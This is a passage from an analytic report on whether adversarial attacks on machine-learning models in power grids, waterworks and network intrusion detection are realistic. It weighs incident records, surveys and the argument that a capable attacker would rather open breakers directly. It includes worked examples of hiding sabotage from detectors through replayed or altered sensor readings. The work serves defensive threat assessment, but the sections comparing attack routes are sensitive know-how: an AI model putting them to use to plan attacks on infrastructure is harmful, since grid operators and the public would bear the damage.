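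They also looked at a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries. The third-placed team did worse by that measure, but a criminal short of time might prefer its approach.

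Research papers rarely measure the money and effort that such a criminal would have to spend. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and classed 88 as work on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none counted people's effort. These papers therefore give an assessor little help in judging whether an attack is worth carrying out.

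Later work has added more argument than data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns models that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a model. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and adds no independent search. It also argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes to the traffic, which require no knowledge of the model and no queries to it.

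An attacker can also fool a model systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. The study's gradient-based attack works the same way, except that it uses the gradient to choose which changes to try. The absence of gradients in real attacks therefore does not show that attackers are leaving models alone. For the grid, though, trial and error requires a copy of the model or a good substitute, since nobody can run thousands of trials on live faults.

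Some catalogues list real attacks on models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases and questions how realistic they are. Most come from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. The paper objects, among other things, that some cases assume an attacker who passes up an easier way to reach the same goal. A catalogue entry may therefore show that a model can fail without showing that anyone had a reason to make it fail.

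### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems. Respondents reported some attacks, including attempts to evade models and poison their training data. These reports are evidence that deployed models do get attacked, but they are weaker evidence than investigated incidents, and an attacker who tried to evade a model may not have used the methods from the research literature.

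A larger survey partly explains why there are few reports. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners in the spring and summer of 2023 which parts of their AI systems outsiders could access. Just over half had models in production.

| What an outsider could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see the model itself, enough for white-box evasion | 4.1% |
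| Submit inputs, with or without seeing the model | 34.6% |
| Submit no queries at all | 36.5% |
| Submit fewer than 100 queries | about 15.5% |
| Submit 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% |
| Submit unlimited queries | about 15.5% |

Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues considered need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Hardly any survey respondent allowed a number in that range, and most allowed either full access or none. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of vulnerable systems may help explain why so few incidents are known.

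These figures apply poorly to a power grid. The survey covered the access companies grant to outsiders, whereas the Nanyang attacker breaks in. The published breakdown of industries includes health care, cybersecurity and car-making but has no separate figure for utilities. About a fifth to a quarter of respondents skipped the relevant questions, and the rest could describe only the access routes they knew about. Presumably almost no grid operators would let a stranger submit voltages to a stability model, but that doesn't change the risk from an intruder.

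### What the absence of cases can show

The argument from this record usually runs as follows:

1. If attackers were fooling models in infrastructure, some cases would have become public.
2. No such case has become public.
3. Attackers are therefore not doing it, or do it very rarely.
4. An attack that nobody carries out is not a credible threat.

The second premise holds for the attacks described above. The first depends on how many models there are to attack and how likely anyone is to notice. Suppose that N operators use such a model for T years, that attackers fool each model λ times a year on average, and that investigators recognise and publish a fraction d of the cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that none becomes public is

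e^(−λdNT)

If each model is attacked once every 50 years on average and one case in five is published, the exponent for 20 operators over three years is −0.02 × 0.2 × 20 × 3, or −0.24. The chance of seeing no published cases is then 79 per cent. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that attacks occur at this rate or not at all should still give the attacks a probability of 44 per cent after seeing no cases.

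By the same formula, the chance of an empty record falls to 5 per cent when λdNT reaches about 3. With the same figures for operators, years and publication, this happens at a rate of 0.25, or one attack on each model every four years. An empty record would not rule out less frequent attacks with much confidence.

For learned stability assessment, even 20 operators is too high a figure. On the public evidence, no control centre uses such a model routinely, so N is zero and the record is certain to be empty whatever attackers want. An assessor therefore cannot infer from the absence of attacks what would happen after operators adopted these models. Phishing detectors face attempts every day, so the rarity of sophisticated attacks on them is informative, but only about criminals who send many low-effort messages and need just a few to get through. The effort and the reward are different for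 a state that prepares one attack for years.

The fraction of cases that anyone notices is also uncertain. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models or respond to them. Some have surely improved in the six years since. In a 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked how detectable attacks were on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 but varied so widely that the researchers could not use them. If the people who run these systems cannot say whether they would notice an attack, their lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

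A successful attack on a stability model could easily pass for an ordinary mistake, since the Nanyang model misses some collapses even when no one attacks it. The chance of discovery would depend on the type of error. Investigators reconstruct large blackouts in detail, and they would probably ask why the model had classified the grid as stable. Few people would look as closely at a false alarm that led to a brief disconnection, because the disconnection would seem to have prevented a collapse. Once operators use such models, a lack of recorded attacks will therefore be stronger evidence that attackers aren't causing missed collapses than that they aren't causing false alarms.

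Operators could make the record more informative by storing the original readings at each substation and, after every fault, comparing them with what the model received. This would expose changes made on the communication links or in the control centre, but not interference at the sensors, because the stored readings would then also be false.

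## Why a strong attacker might not bother with the model

The intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had taken over the operators' workstations and used them to open circuit breakers. If the power companies had been running a learned stability model, the intruders would have had no reason to fool it. The bypass objection is that, in general, an attacker strong enough to mount an adversarial attack would use a direct attack instead.

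The objection that a strong attacker might not bother with the model can hold even if the adversarial attack works perfectly, the attacker can meet every requirement, and a wrong output would serve the attacker's goal. But it is easy to overuse, because "they could just open the breakers" sounds conclusive even when the attacker can't reach a breaker.

### The argument step by step

Song and colleagues make the objection in a single sentence. Their "ill-motivated" intruder in the control centre, they write, "should directly subvert the VSA results" (the verdicts of the voltage stability assessment). Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

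1. To fool the model, the intruder must be able to alter the readings inside the control centre before the model receives them.
2. An intruder who can do that can also alter the model's verdict.
3. A false verdict does the same harm whether the intruder produces it by altering the readings or by overwriting the verdict.
4. Overwriting the verdict takes less work and succeeds more often.
5. Overwriting the verdict is no more likely to lead to the intruder's discovery.
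6. Attackers do not choose a method when they have another that is at least as good in every respect they care about and better in some.

If all six hold, this intruder will not bother to fool the model.

The first premise only describes the attack, and the fourth is safe to assume. Even under the most effective of the six adversarial attacks, the model was still right some of the time. An attacker who overwrites the model's output makes it wrong every time, and needs neither a perturbation nor a copy of the model.

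The second premise depends on how the control centre separates its computers. The readings may arrive on one server and the model may run on another, with different passwords for each. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat a model's inputs and outputs as separate assets. In their scheme, someone who can change an input at will can only influence the output. Controlling the output is a further capability, which the intruder may lack. Song and colleagues do not describe how the computers are separated, so they are assuming the premise. That assumption is reasonable if the intruder has access to the whole network.

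The third premise fails if operators look at more than the verdict. An operator who sees many low voltages on a screen may distrust a message that the grid is stable. But if the intruder alters the readings early enough, the voltages on the screen change too and no longer contradict the message. Song and colleagues do not discuss the fifth premise.

The intruder has other options besides overwriting the verdict. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (2018) mentions an attacker who breaks into the operation room and changes the trained model's weights. This requires access to a stored file instead of live data, and it affects the model's verdict on every later fault, so the attacker doesn't have to time it. An intruder who reaches the operators' controls can ignore the model and open breakers. The objection succeeds if any of these options is better for the attacker than fooling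 the model.

Song and colleagues apply this reasoning only inside the control centre. They conclude that attacks on the communication links and sensors have "certain credibility", but they do not ask what else those attackers could do, for example with the master keys to the links. They needed to consider this to support their conclusion.

### Earlier and later versions

Software engineers have used the same argument for years to separate real security flaws from false alarms. Raymond Chen's Microsoft blog post *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2013) discusses a report that anyone could force a computer to restart by creating a file with a certain name in a certain directory. Only administrators can write to that directory, and they can already shut the computer down. Chen compares this to someone cleared to enter a plant's control room, who could trip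 the plant by throwing all the auxiliary switches but could also press the emergency shutdown button.

Raymond Chen answered such a report as recently as July 2026. It warned that an attacker could turn off two security features by editing settings that only an administrator can edit. Chen, who had already published a post on the same mistake, compared this to calling a lock insecure because it opens from the inside. In his view, the flaw lies in whatever should have kept the attacker from reaching those settings.

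His rule only determines what counts as a security vulnerability, and he still promised to fix the file bug. The rule also works best on a single computer, where an administrator can do almost anything. A power grid has no such administrator. Different people and networks control the sensors, links, model and breakers, so an assessor cannot assume that an attacker who controls one also controls the rest.

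Gilmer and colleagues applied the argument to adversarial examples in 2018. Their best-known case is a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars misread it. A subtle alteration takes expertise to make and may fail on the real car or in different light. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. The car will not detect a fallen sign, whatever the distance, angle or weather.

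Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have signs have none, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a classifier that resists tiny changes but performs worse on ordinary signs would not obviously be an improvement. For every scenario, they ask how likely a motivated attacker is to prefer an adversarial perturbation over attacks that involve no machine learning. At a guarded entrance, for example, they expect an intruder to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to glasses that fool only the camera, because the intruder also has to get past the guard.

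*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers of deployed models have methods other than adversarial examples. Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris go further in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They consider an attacker who alters a medical scan so that a model changes a patient's diagnosis. They argue that getting at the scan and altering it undetected would take far more effort than changing the patient's medical record, which has the same result.

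Raff and colleagues sort attacks on models into four groups. An attack is "realistic" if someone could carry it out and reasonably expect to succeed, and "unrealistic" if it is unlikely unless the defender is negligent. It is "solvable" if existing techniques can largely prevent it without a specially hardened model. It is "impractical" if the attacker would need so much information that the attack would take an unreasonable amount of resources.

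| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box (partial knowledge) | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering the model's input | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Inversion: stealing the model or its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning: corrupting the training data | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

These ratings are Raff and colleagues' judgements, not counts of attacks. They rate every white-box attack as impractical because someone who knows everything about a model and its data "probably has easier ways" to do harm. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, but because owners guard their models' parameters closely. It describes the most realistic attacker as one who develops the attack on a substitute model and interacts with the real one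 only to deliver it.

An attacker can know a model without having power over the system around it. In one of Raff and colleagues' own cases, researchers took apart Cylance, an antivirus product that anyone could install, and learned how to make it pass malicious files as safe. Raff and colleagues class this as a white-box evasion, yet they call a hardened model one of the only workable defences. The researchers knew the detector fully but had no control over its customers' computers. Similarly, an attacker might get a copy of a stability model from a vendor that sells it to several utilities and still have no access to any control centre.

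There is also less evidence for this argument than its popularity suggests. Raff and colleagues check eight supposedly real-world attacks for six problems. The first is that the attacker must "forgo an easier alternative to achieve the same goals". They find this problem in only one of the eight, a printed pattern worn on a hat to defeat face recognition. In four cases, they find that the attack would not meet a real attacker's goals at all. None of the eight concerns a power grid, and the sample is far too small to estimate a rate from. Still, the results suggest that assessors should consider what an attack would achieve before looking for an easier one.

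### When one attack dominates another

These writers all state the objection informally. A reconstruction that fits their examples compares an adversarial attack, A, with some alternative, B. B dominates A if

R(B) ⊆ R(A), C(B) ≤ C(A), G(B) ≥ G(A) and D(B) ≤ D(A),

and B is strictly better on at least one of the four.

R is the set of things the attack requires, such as a key, a foothold on a network or a copy of the training data. ⊆ means that whoever can carry out A already has everything needed for B. C is the further money, time and skill the attack takes. G is how far the attack is expected to advance the attacker's goal, allowing for the chance of failure. D is the chance that someone detects the attack or traces it to the attacker.

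If B dominates A, an attacker who cares about these four things has no reason to choose A. B may be a direct attack or a cruder way of altering the same data. A constant increase in every voltage or a replayed recovery might work as a cruder alternative, but random noise would not, because it hardly affects the stability model.

Attack B dominates attack A only if it is at least as good in every respect and needs no access that A does not. If B is cheaper and more reliable but easier to trace, neither dominates, and the choice depends on how much the attacker fears being traced. If B needs access that A does not, B does not dominate A either, and the assessor has to ask which kind of access is easier to get. An attack is therefore not credible just because no alternative dominates it, since an outsider may have a much easier route that needs different access.

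The result also depends on how the assessor describes the attacker's goal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, by Gilmer and colleagues, assumes an attacker succeeds exactly when the model makes an error. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) instead connects an attack to the operational objective it defeats, since an attacker can cause a failure by manipulating a workflow or the people who use the model. For someone who wants a blackout, a model error is only one of several means. But if the attacker wants the error itself, for instance to embarrass a carmaker or slip past a detector, the attack must make the model's answer wrong.

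### Too little access and too much

An attacker needs a certain amount of access before an adversarial attack works. More access makes it work better, but also makes it more likely that a direct attack is available. Suppose that fooling the model becomes possible once the attacker controls n₁ communication links, and that a dominating direct attack becomes possible at n₂. The adversarial attack is then worth considering only for an attacker who controls n links, where

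n₁ ≤ n < n₂

If n₂ is no larger than n₁, there is no such attacker.

The Nanyang rule of thumb gives n₁ = 20 for the 39-bus grid. The value of n₂ depends on what else the links carry. An attacker might want a blackout and not mind if investigators recognise it as an attack. In the first of two hypothetical networks, each link carries measurements to the control centre and breaker commands back, and opening breakers at three substations is enough to black out the region.

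| | Fooling the model | Opening the breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Links the attacker must control | 20 | 3 |
| Other needs | Training data, a perturbation and a dangerous fault | Knowledge of which breakers to open |
| Time the attacker must stay hidden | A year | A month |
| Chance that nobody finds a compromised link in that time | 30% | 98.5% |
| Chance of a blackout if nobody does | 22% | 90% |

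These figures are illustrative, except for the 20 links. The 22 per cent comes from the earlier example of an attacker who waits a year for a dangerous fault. The row above it assumes that the operator has a 0.5 per cent chance each month of finding any given compromised link, independently of the others. The chance that the operator finds none of 20 links over 12 months is 0.995²⁴⁰, or 30 per cent. For three links over one month, it is 0.995³, or 98.5 per cent.

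On this network, opening the breakers is the better attack in every row of the table. An attacker with the 20 links needed for the adversarial attack (n₁) also has the three needed for the direct one (n₂), which becomes available much earlier. Someone who has stolen the training data probably also knows which breakers matter.

On the second network, the same links carry only measurements. Breaker commands travel separately and use different keys. Even an attacker who controls all 39 measurement links can't open a breaker through them, so the direct attack requires access that the adversarial one does not. An attacker with 20 links can no longer use them to open breakers instead of attacking the model.

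Song and colleagues do not say which network they mean. Their model receives 100 readings a second from each bus, which suggests a dedicated stream of measurements, and an operator might well keep such a stream separate from its commands. This is an inference from the data rate, so an assessor would have to check it against the operator's network.

Even on the second network, the attacker has simpler ways to interfere with the data. Blocking the 20 links would cut off half the model's input without requiring keys or perturbations, but the operator would notice the missing data and could fall back on other tools. Replaying a recorded recovery would show the operator plausible voltages, and if it misled the model as often as a universal perturbation does, it would probably be the better attack.

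The objection also applies to the universal perturbations that Song and colleagues think an attacker could introduce at the sensors. Someone who can place transmitters near 20 substations unnoticed can probably damage exposed equipment at a few of them. For an attacker who only wants a blackout, physical sabotage would require fewer sites, no training data and no waiting. An attacker would therefore need a special reason to choose the sensor attack, such as wanting the blackout to look like an accident. Song and colleagues call the universal attacks credible without considering physical sabotage as an alternative.

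Researchers sometimes assume that the attacker cannot attack the grid directly. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) studies agents that learn by trial and error to control a power grid. In its threat model, the attacker can change what the agent observes but cannot change the real voltages or cut a power line. This is a sensible way to isolate a weakness in the agent, but it doesn't show whether anyone would exploit it.

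The same study supports its claim that attackers can get into grid networks by citing an Idaho National Laboratory demonstration, in which manipulated protective relays caused a generator to lose synchronisation with the grid. Evidence that an attacker could reach a model's data often suggests, as in this case, that the attacker could attack the grid directly without having to fool the model.

### Reasons to fool the model anyway

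**Stealth.** An altered reading may attract less attention than a forged command. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can be used for longer before anyone detects it. This helps an attacker who wants many small errors, such as a series of slightly wrong demand forecasts, but matters much less for a single blackout, which everyone will notice. Before the blackout, the attacker has to hide the compromised links as well as the perturbation. The adversarial attack in the worked example needs more links for longer, so on those figures it is far more likely to be caught before it does any harm.

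An attacker who must avoid blame has one reason to target the model instead of opening the breakers directly. An operator who later finds breaker commands that nobody in the control room sent will suspect an attack, while a collapse that the model missed could pass for an ordinary mistake.

To gain deniability in the worked example, however, the attacker gives up a 90 per cent chance of a blackout for a 22 per cent chance and cannot choose the date. A state that wants to weaken confidence in a rival's grid over several years might accept that, but one that wants an outage to coincide with a military operation hardly could. An intruder in the control centre gains less deniability, because altered readings and an altered verdict leave traces on computers that the same investigators would examine.

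Someone who can alter a model's input may have no power over anything else. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, stress that people who submit data to a model can influence it without access to the model or the computers that run it. They have in mind a doctor who is entitled to submit scans. The objection that an attacker would bypass the model is weakest in such cases, because the direct attacks all require something the attacker does not have.

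On a grid, the privileges to alter measurements and to operate breakers are separate in practice only if an intruder who has one can't easily gain the other. The attackers in the Ukrainian case began in the office networks and reached the operators' workstations. An assessor should therefore find out how hard it would be to get from the measurement server to the breaker controls. If it takes an afternoon, attacking the breakers directly is only slightly more demanding than attacking the model, and probably much more effective.

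An attack that bypasses the model may fail because someone is checking for it. Finlayson and colleagues fooled models that detect a diabetic eye disease, a collapsed lung and melanoma. A dishonest doctor seeking payment for unnecessary treatment could instead submit a genuine image from another patient who has the disease. But retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a person. An insurer could compare the new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for the same person among images from other claimants. An adversarial version of the patient's own image would pass both checks.

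Raff and colleagues answer that the attacker could change the medical record instead. An attacker who can enter the hospital's records and wants to change a diagnosis therefore doesn't need an adversarial attack. But changing the record would not help a doctor whose insurer runs its own model on the scan before paying, because the model's output would contradict the false record. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to introduce such models, and they describe the identity checks as something insurers could build. Their example shows how a check can make an adversarial attack worthwhile, but not that doctors face such checks.

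Human review can also make a direct attack the better choice. Gilmer and colleagues consider a cheque altered so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will see the mismatch, so the bank will reverse the payment sooner than it would with an ordinary forgery. A number plate altered so that a traffic camera misreads it has a similar weakness, because a person can review the photograph or the wrongly fined driver can contest the ticket. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a spray that overexposes the photograph would serve the attacker better, since a human reviewer could not read the plate either.

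A control centre could digitally sign each of the stability model's verdicts, so that the operators' screens reject any that an intruder has overwritten. The intruder would then have to attack the readings instead, if the centre had not protected them in the same way. Requiring a second person to approve certain breaker commands could have a similar effect. The public work on the Nanyang model does not describe such checks, so an assessor would have to ask the operator about them.

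An adversarial attack can take a lot of work to develop but little to repeat. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, adds his own view to their paper, arguing that for security the number of possible errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical image models start from one of a few standard networks, which could make attacks easier to transfer between them.

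Suppose an adversarial attack takes 100 days to develop and 5 more at each site, while a direct attack takes 10 days to develop and 15 at each site. For one site, the direct attack takes 25 days and the adversarial attack takes 105. At nine sites both take 145 days, and beyond that the adversarial attack is faster.

Adversarial attacks on stability models are hard to reuse. Each grid has its own buses and layout, so the attacker would need new training data, a new perturbation and another 20 or so links every time. If this took 60 days at each site, the adversarial attack would never save time over a direct one. Direct attacks can also be reused, since malware such as Industroyer uses protocols common to grid equipment elsewhere. Reuse is a better argument for attacking models that receive the same kind of input everywhere, such as those in cars.

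### Attacks used together, and attacks that become worthwhile

An attacker may want to combine a direct attack with an attack on the model, though the bypass objection treats them as alternatives. Opening breakers can start a disturbance, and fooling the stability model can keep the operator from limiting it. An assessor should then ask whether adding the attack on the model would do enough extra damage to justify the extra work. Raff and colleagues note that states have the resources to pursue many routes at once, so combined attacks are most likely to matter when the attacker is a state.

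Even so, the attacker has other ways to hinder the operator. On the network where the links also carry breaker commands, the attacker could block the commands that disconnect customers, which would stop the operator from relieving the grid whatever the model concluded. On a network where breaker commands travel over separate links, an attacker who had physically caused a fault would have more use for a false verdict from the model.

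An adversarial attack can also become the attacker's easiest option without any change in the model. Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its standard security and the accuracy of its models, "the adversarial attack will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". In the worked example, an operator who gives breaker commands their own network and keys turns the first network into the second. This removes a dominating alternative without making the adversarial attack any easier. The operator is still much safer, because the attacker now needs 20 links and a well-timed fault instead of three links.

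### Four attackers

Song and colleagues are right about an intruder who has broad control of the control centre's computers. Overwriting the model's verdict or changing its weights would be easier than fooling it, and sending breaker commands would be more effective. But an employee who maintains the measurement feed may be unable to change the model or operate the controls. That employee can already alter readings from every bus and could pass off the changes as a calibration fault. Fooling the model is more credible for the employee than for the intruder, though the employee could also try cruder alterations first.

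**The attacker on the substation links.** If breaker commands use the same links and keys, opening the breakers directly is better than attacking the model for almost anyone who wants a blackout. Separate links and keys would remove this objection to the adversarial attack, but the attack would still be difficult. Even then, an attacker who has compromised 20 links has probably found a weakness common to all of them, such as a flaw in one model of router, and may be able to open breakers if the command network uses that router too. An assessor should therefore check for shared equipment as well as shared links. The Nanyang study does not describe such a network, so these judgements are based on how one could be arranged.

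Someone who works for a weather service, or has broken into it, has no route from there to a utility's breakers or generators. This attacker can't use the usual direct attacks, so the objection is weaker against forecast tampering than against either attack on the stability model. But the attacker may not need adversarial machine learning. Reporting every winter night as slightly too warm should make a demand model predict less heating, and the attacker can work that out without computing gradients.

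Someone who wants to profit from the electricity market may not need to alter the forecast. An employee who sees it before the utilities do could trade on it. The profit might be smaller, because the utilities would still receive a correct forecast, but there would be no false data for anyone to find. Chen, Tan and Zhang did not compare the attacker's options in their load-forecasting study, so this comparison also rests on reasoning.

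**The person who places an object by the road.** This attacker can reach the model's input more easily than the other three, but anyone who can put a sticker on a stop sign can also knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues' argument holds if the attacker wants any crash at all. It is weaker if the attacker wants cars with one company's software to fail while other drivers notice nothing. A fallen sign affects every driver and a passer-by may report it, whereas a small sticker might stay in place for weeks.

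The stickers that steered a Tesla towards the opposite lane are harder to dismiss, because a car that copes with missing signs may still follow a false lane marking. An attacker could simply paint a line on the road instead, and so has a reason not to bother with a subtle perturbation. But the painted line would also fool the model, so the carmaker still has to make the car ignore it. Under Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition, the line is an adversarial example too.

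## When the model under attack is a detector

Some models in infrastructure are used to detect attackers. An intrusion detector checks network traffic or equipment records for signs of an intruder, and an anomaly detector at a plant flags sensor readings that do not fit normal operation. A wrong output from either does no damage by itself but gives an attacker more time to do damage by other means.

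The bypass objection changes when the model is a detector, because fooling a detector is a way to hide a direct attack rather than replace it. The assessor therefore has to compare the direct attack alone with the same attack plus the effort to hide it.

Suppose an intruder at a waterworks needs ten days to wear out the pumps by making them start and stop too often. If the detector has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the intruder each day, the chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. If fooling the detector cuts the daily risk to 2 per cent, the chance of finishing rises to 82 per cent. If there is also a separate 5 per cent risk each day that someone discovers the tampering itself, the chance of finishing is 49 per cent, still more than four times what it was without the deception.

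The benefit of fooling a detector depends on how long the attack takes. Opening circuit breakers takes minutes, so an alarm at that moment comes too late to prevent the outage. An attacker who plans to open breakers has more reason to fool a detector during the preparation, while exploring the network and collecting passwords.

The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. While it interfered with the centrifuges, it replayed sensor readings from normal operation, so the plant's monitoring showed nothing wrong. The replay itself did no damage, but it hid readings that might have led staff to stop the process. Stuxnet is evidence that attackers want to hide their attacks from monitoring, but not that they would do so by fooling a learned model, since they did not have to fool one at Natanz.

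### Replay against a learned detector

A conventional alarm sounds when a reading crosses a fixed limit. A reconstruction-based detector instead learns how a plant's readings normally relate to one another. It rebuilds each set of readings from what it has learned and compares the result with the real set. In simplified notation, it raises an alarm if

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² > τ

Here xᵢ is one of n readings, x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value, and τ is the threshold.

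A water tank shows why this makes replay harder. Normally, 50 cubic metres flow in and 50 flow out each hour, so the level stays constant. An attacker increases the inflow to 80 to make the tank overflow, and wants to hide the rising level. A simple detector checks whether inflow minus outflow equals the rate at which the tank fills.

| Readings the detector receives | Inflow | Outflow | Filling rate | Mismatch |
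|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings during the attack | 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Old readings replayed for the level only | 80 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Old readings replayed for all three | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Outflow and level altered to fit the true inflow | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Replaying only the level readings creates a mismatch that the attack itself did not cause. An attacker who cannot alter the inflow reading does better to fake an outflow reading that is consistent with it.

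Erba and Taormina (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, found the same problem with real detectors. Replay performed badly, and even increased alarms, when the attacker could manipulate less than 95 per cent of the features. They attribute this to hidden correlations that a partial replay fails to reproduce. In a plant with 100 readings, an attacker who controlled 90 of them could therefore set off more alarms by replaying old data.

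Erba and Taormina's own black-box attacks worked against detectors based on an autoencoder (a network that compresses the readings and then rebuilds them), a convolutional network, and an LSTM (a network designed for sequences). They also carried out the attacks in real time on a physical industrial testbed, which is better evidence than a simulation that an attacker could deliver the altered data in time. The test does not show how an intruder would gain control of the sensors.

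The result also matters for voltage stability assessment, where replaying an old voltage recovery looked like an easier alternative to an adversarial perturbation. An attacker who controlled half the buses would mix recorded voltages with true ones. The stability model might still accept the mixture, but a reconstruction-based detector running alongside would probably flag it.

### Altered features and altered traffic

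A network intrusion detector usually receives a list of features for each connection, such as its duration and the size of its largest packet, which software computes from the raw traffic. In a feature-space attack, the researcher edits this list. In a problem-space attack, the attacker changes the traffic itself, and the software computes new features from it.

Suppose an intruder sends 1,200 bytes of stolen data in packets of 200, 200, 200 and 600 bytes. The intruder uses a substitute model to calculate that the detector would accept the connection if its largest packet were 250 bytes and nothing else changed.

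| | Packets | Total bytes | Average size | Largest packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 4 | 1,200 | 300 | 600 |
| Features the intruder wants | 4 | 1,200 | 300 | 250 |
| Traffic after splitting the largest packet | 6 | 1,200 | 200 | 250 |

Four packets of at most 250 bytes cannot carry 1,200 bytes, so no real connection has the desired features. Splitting the largest packet into pieces of 250, 250 and 100 bytes gives the right maximum but changes the number of packets and their average size. These changes may make the connection look more suspicious. The intruder also has no direct control over features computed from the other computer's replies.

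The altered traffic must still carry out the attack. A network discards packets with faulty headers, and changing the contents of a malicious request may make it harmless. This is less of a problem for someone hiding an attack on a plant, because the false sensor readings are separate from the commands that do the damage. In the tank example, the attacker can report any outflow without affecting the flood.

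### A realistic attack on a grid detector

In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025) object that many researchers attack detectors without explaining how anyone could do so in practice. They assume the attacker is an insider with administrative access to a grid's network. This person knows which features the detector uses and has data from the same system, but does not know the detector's algorithm and cannot test inputs on it.

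The data come from a small test grid that Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built with two generators and four circuit breakers. Some records show normal operation or natural events, while others show attacks, such as false commands to open a breaker. Mutua and colleagues used half the data to train the detectors and gave the other half to the attacker to train substitutes.

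They then used FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which ranks the inputs by their influence on the output and changes the most influential ones. The table gives accuracy for three standard classifiers.

| Detector | Unaltered data | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.45 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
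| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

The naive Bayes figures mean little, because half the records are malicious and random guessing would score 50 per cent. The XGBoost results are more informative. If the attacker altered only the malicious records, the 22.6-point fall in XGBoost's overall accuracy means that the share of attacks it missed rose by about 45 percentage points. On the same assumption, the smaller FGSM perturbation raised that share by about 13 points.

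That estimate is necessary because the study does not clearly report how many attacks went undetected. Mutua and colleagues use recall as the detection rate, but on unaltered data each detector's recall equals its accuracy to four decimal places, so they probably averaged recall over malicious and benign records.

An insider could plausibly have the knowledge the attack assumes, but could not learn which records were malicious by watching network traffic, and the substitutes need those labels. The perturbations are less realistic. Mutua and colleagues say that their approach works on traffic and respects its constraints, but they generated the attacks by applying a standard software toolbox to rows of data. Most of that data does not describe traffic. Of the 128 inputs listed in their preprint, 116 are electrical measurements and related values from four measuring units, and only 12 come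 from control-room logs.

In one of the paper's own examples, an operator could catch even the mildest version of JSMA shown by comparing the frequency readings from four units. The units are on the same small grid, where the frequency should be almost the same everywhere in steady operation. Before the attack, they report between 59.984 and 59.988 hertz. After the mildest version, they report between 60.059 and 60.468, so the gap between the highest and lowest readings is about a hundred times wider. After the strongest version shown, they report between 62.376 and 62.676.

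Mutua and colleagues take the higher frequencies as evidence that the undetected attack could damage the system, since problems can arise above 60.3 hertz. But changing the recorded readings does not change the grid's actual frequency. If the readings are false, the equipment is still running at about 60 hertz, and the false readings would probably set off a simple limit alarm. If the grid is actually running at 62 hertz, the attacker has already disturbed it by some other means. The experiment is good evidence that attacks transfer from a substitute model to a different detector, but weak evidence that an insider could use these particular perturbations unnoticed.

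### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, think the gap between research and practice is much wider. They first published the argument in 2023, and the 2026 draft adds a review of attacks published since 2022. They are concerned with ordinary computer networks, and mainly with attackers from outside the organisation.

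They argue that an outsider, who has no access to the computed features, would have to change packets instead. To choose the changes, the outsider must know which features the detector uses and how it processes them. The changed packets must remain valid and malicious, and the side effects of the changes must not give them away. The outsider also cannot learn by trial and error, because a detector sends its alerts to the network's own staff.

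They identify three approaches that might work anyway, each with a catch:

- The attacker can pad packets with random bytes, which requires no knowledge of the detector but may make the traffic easier to detect.
- The attacker can infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor use, but these also vary for unrelated reasons, and watching them for long increases the risk of discovery.
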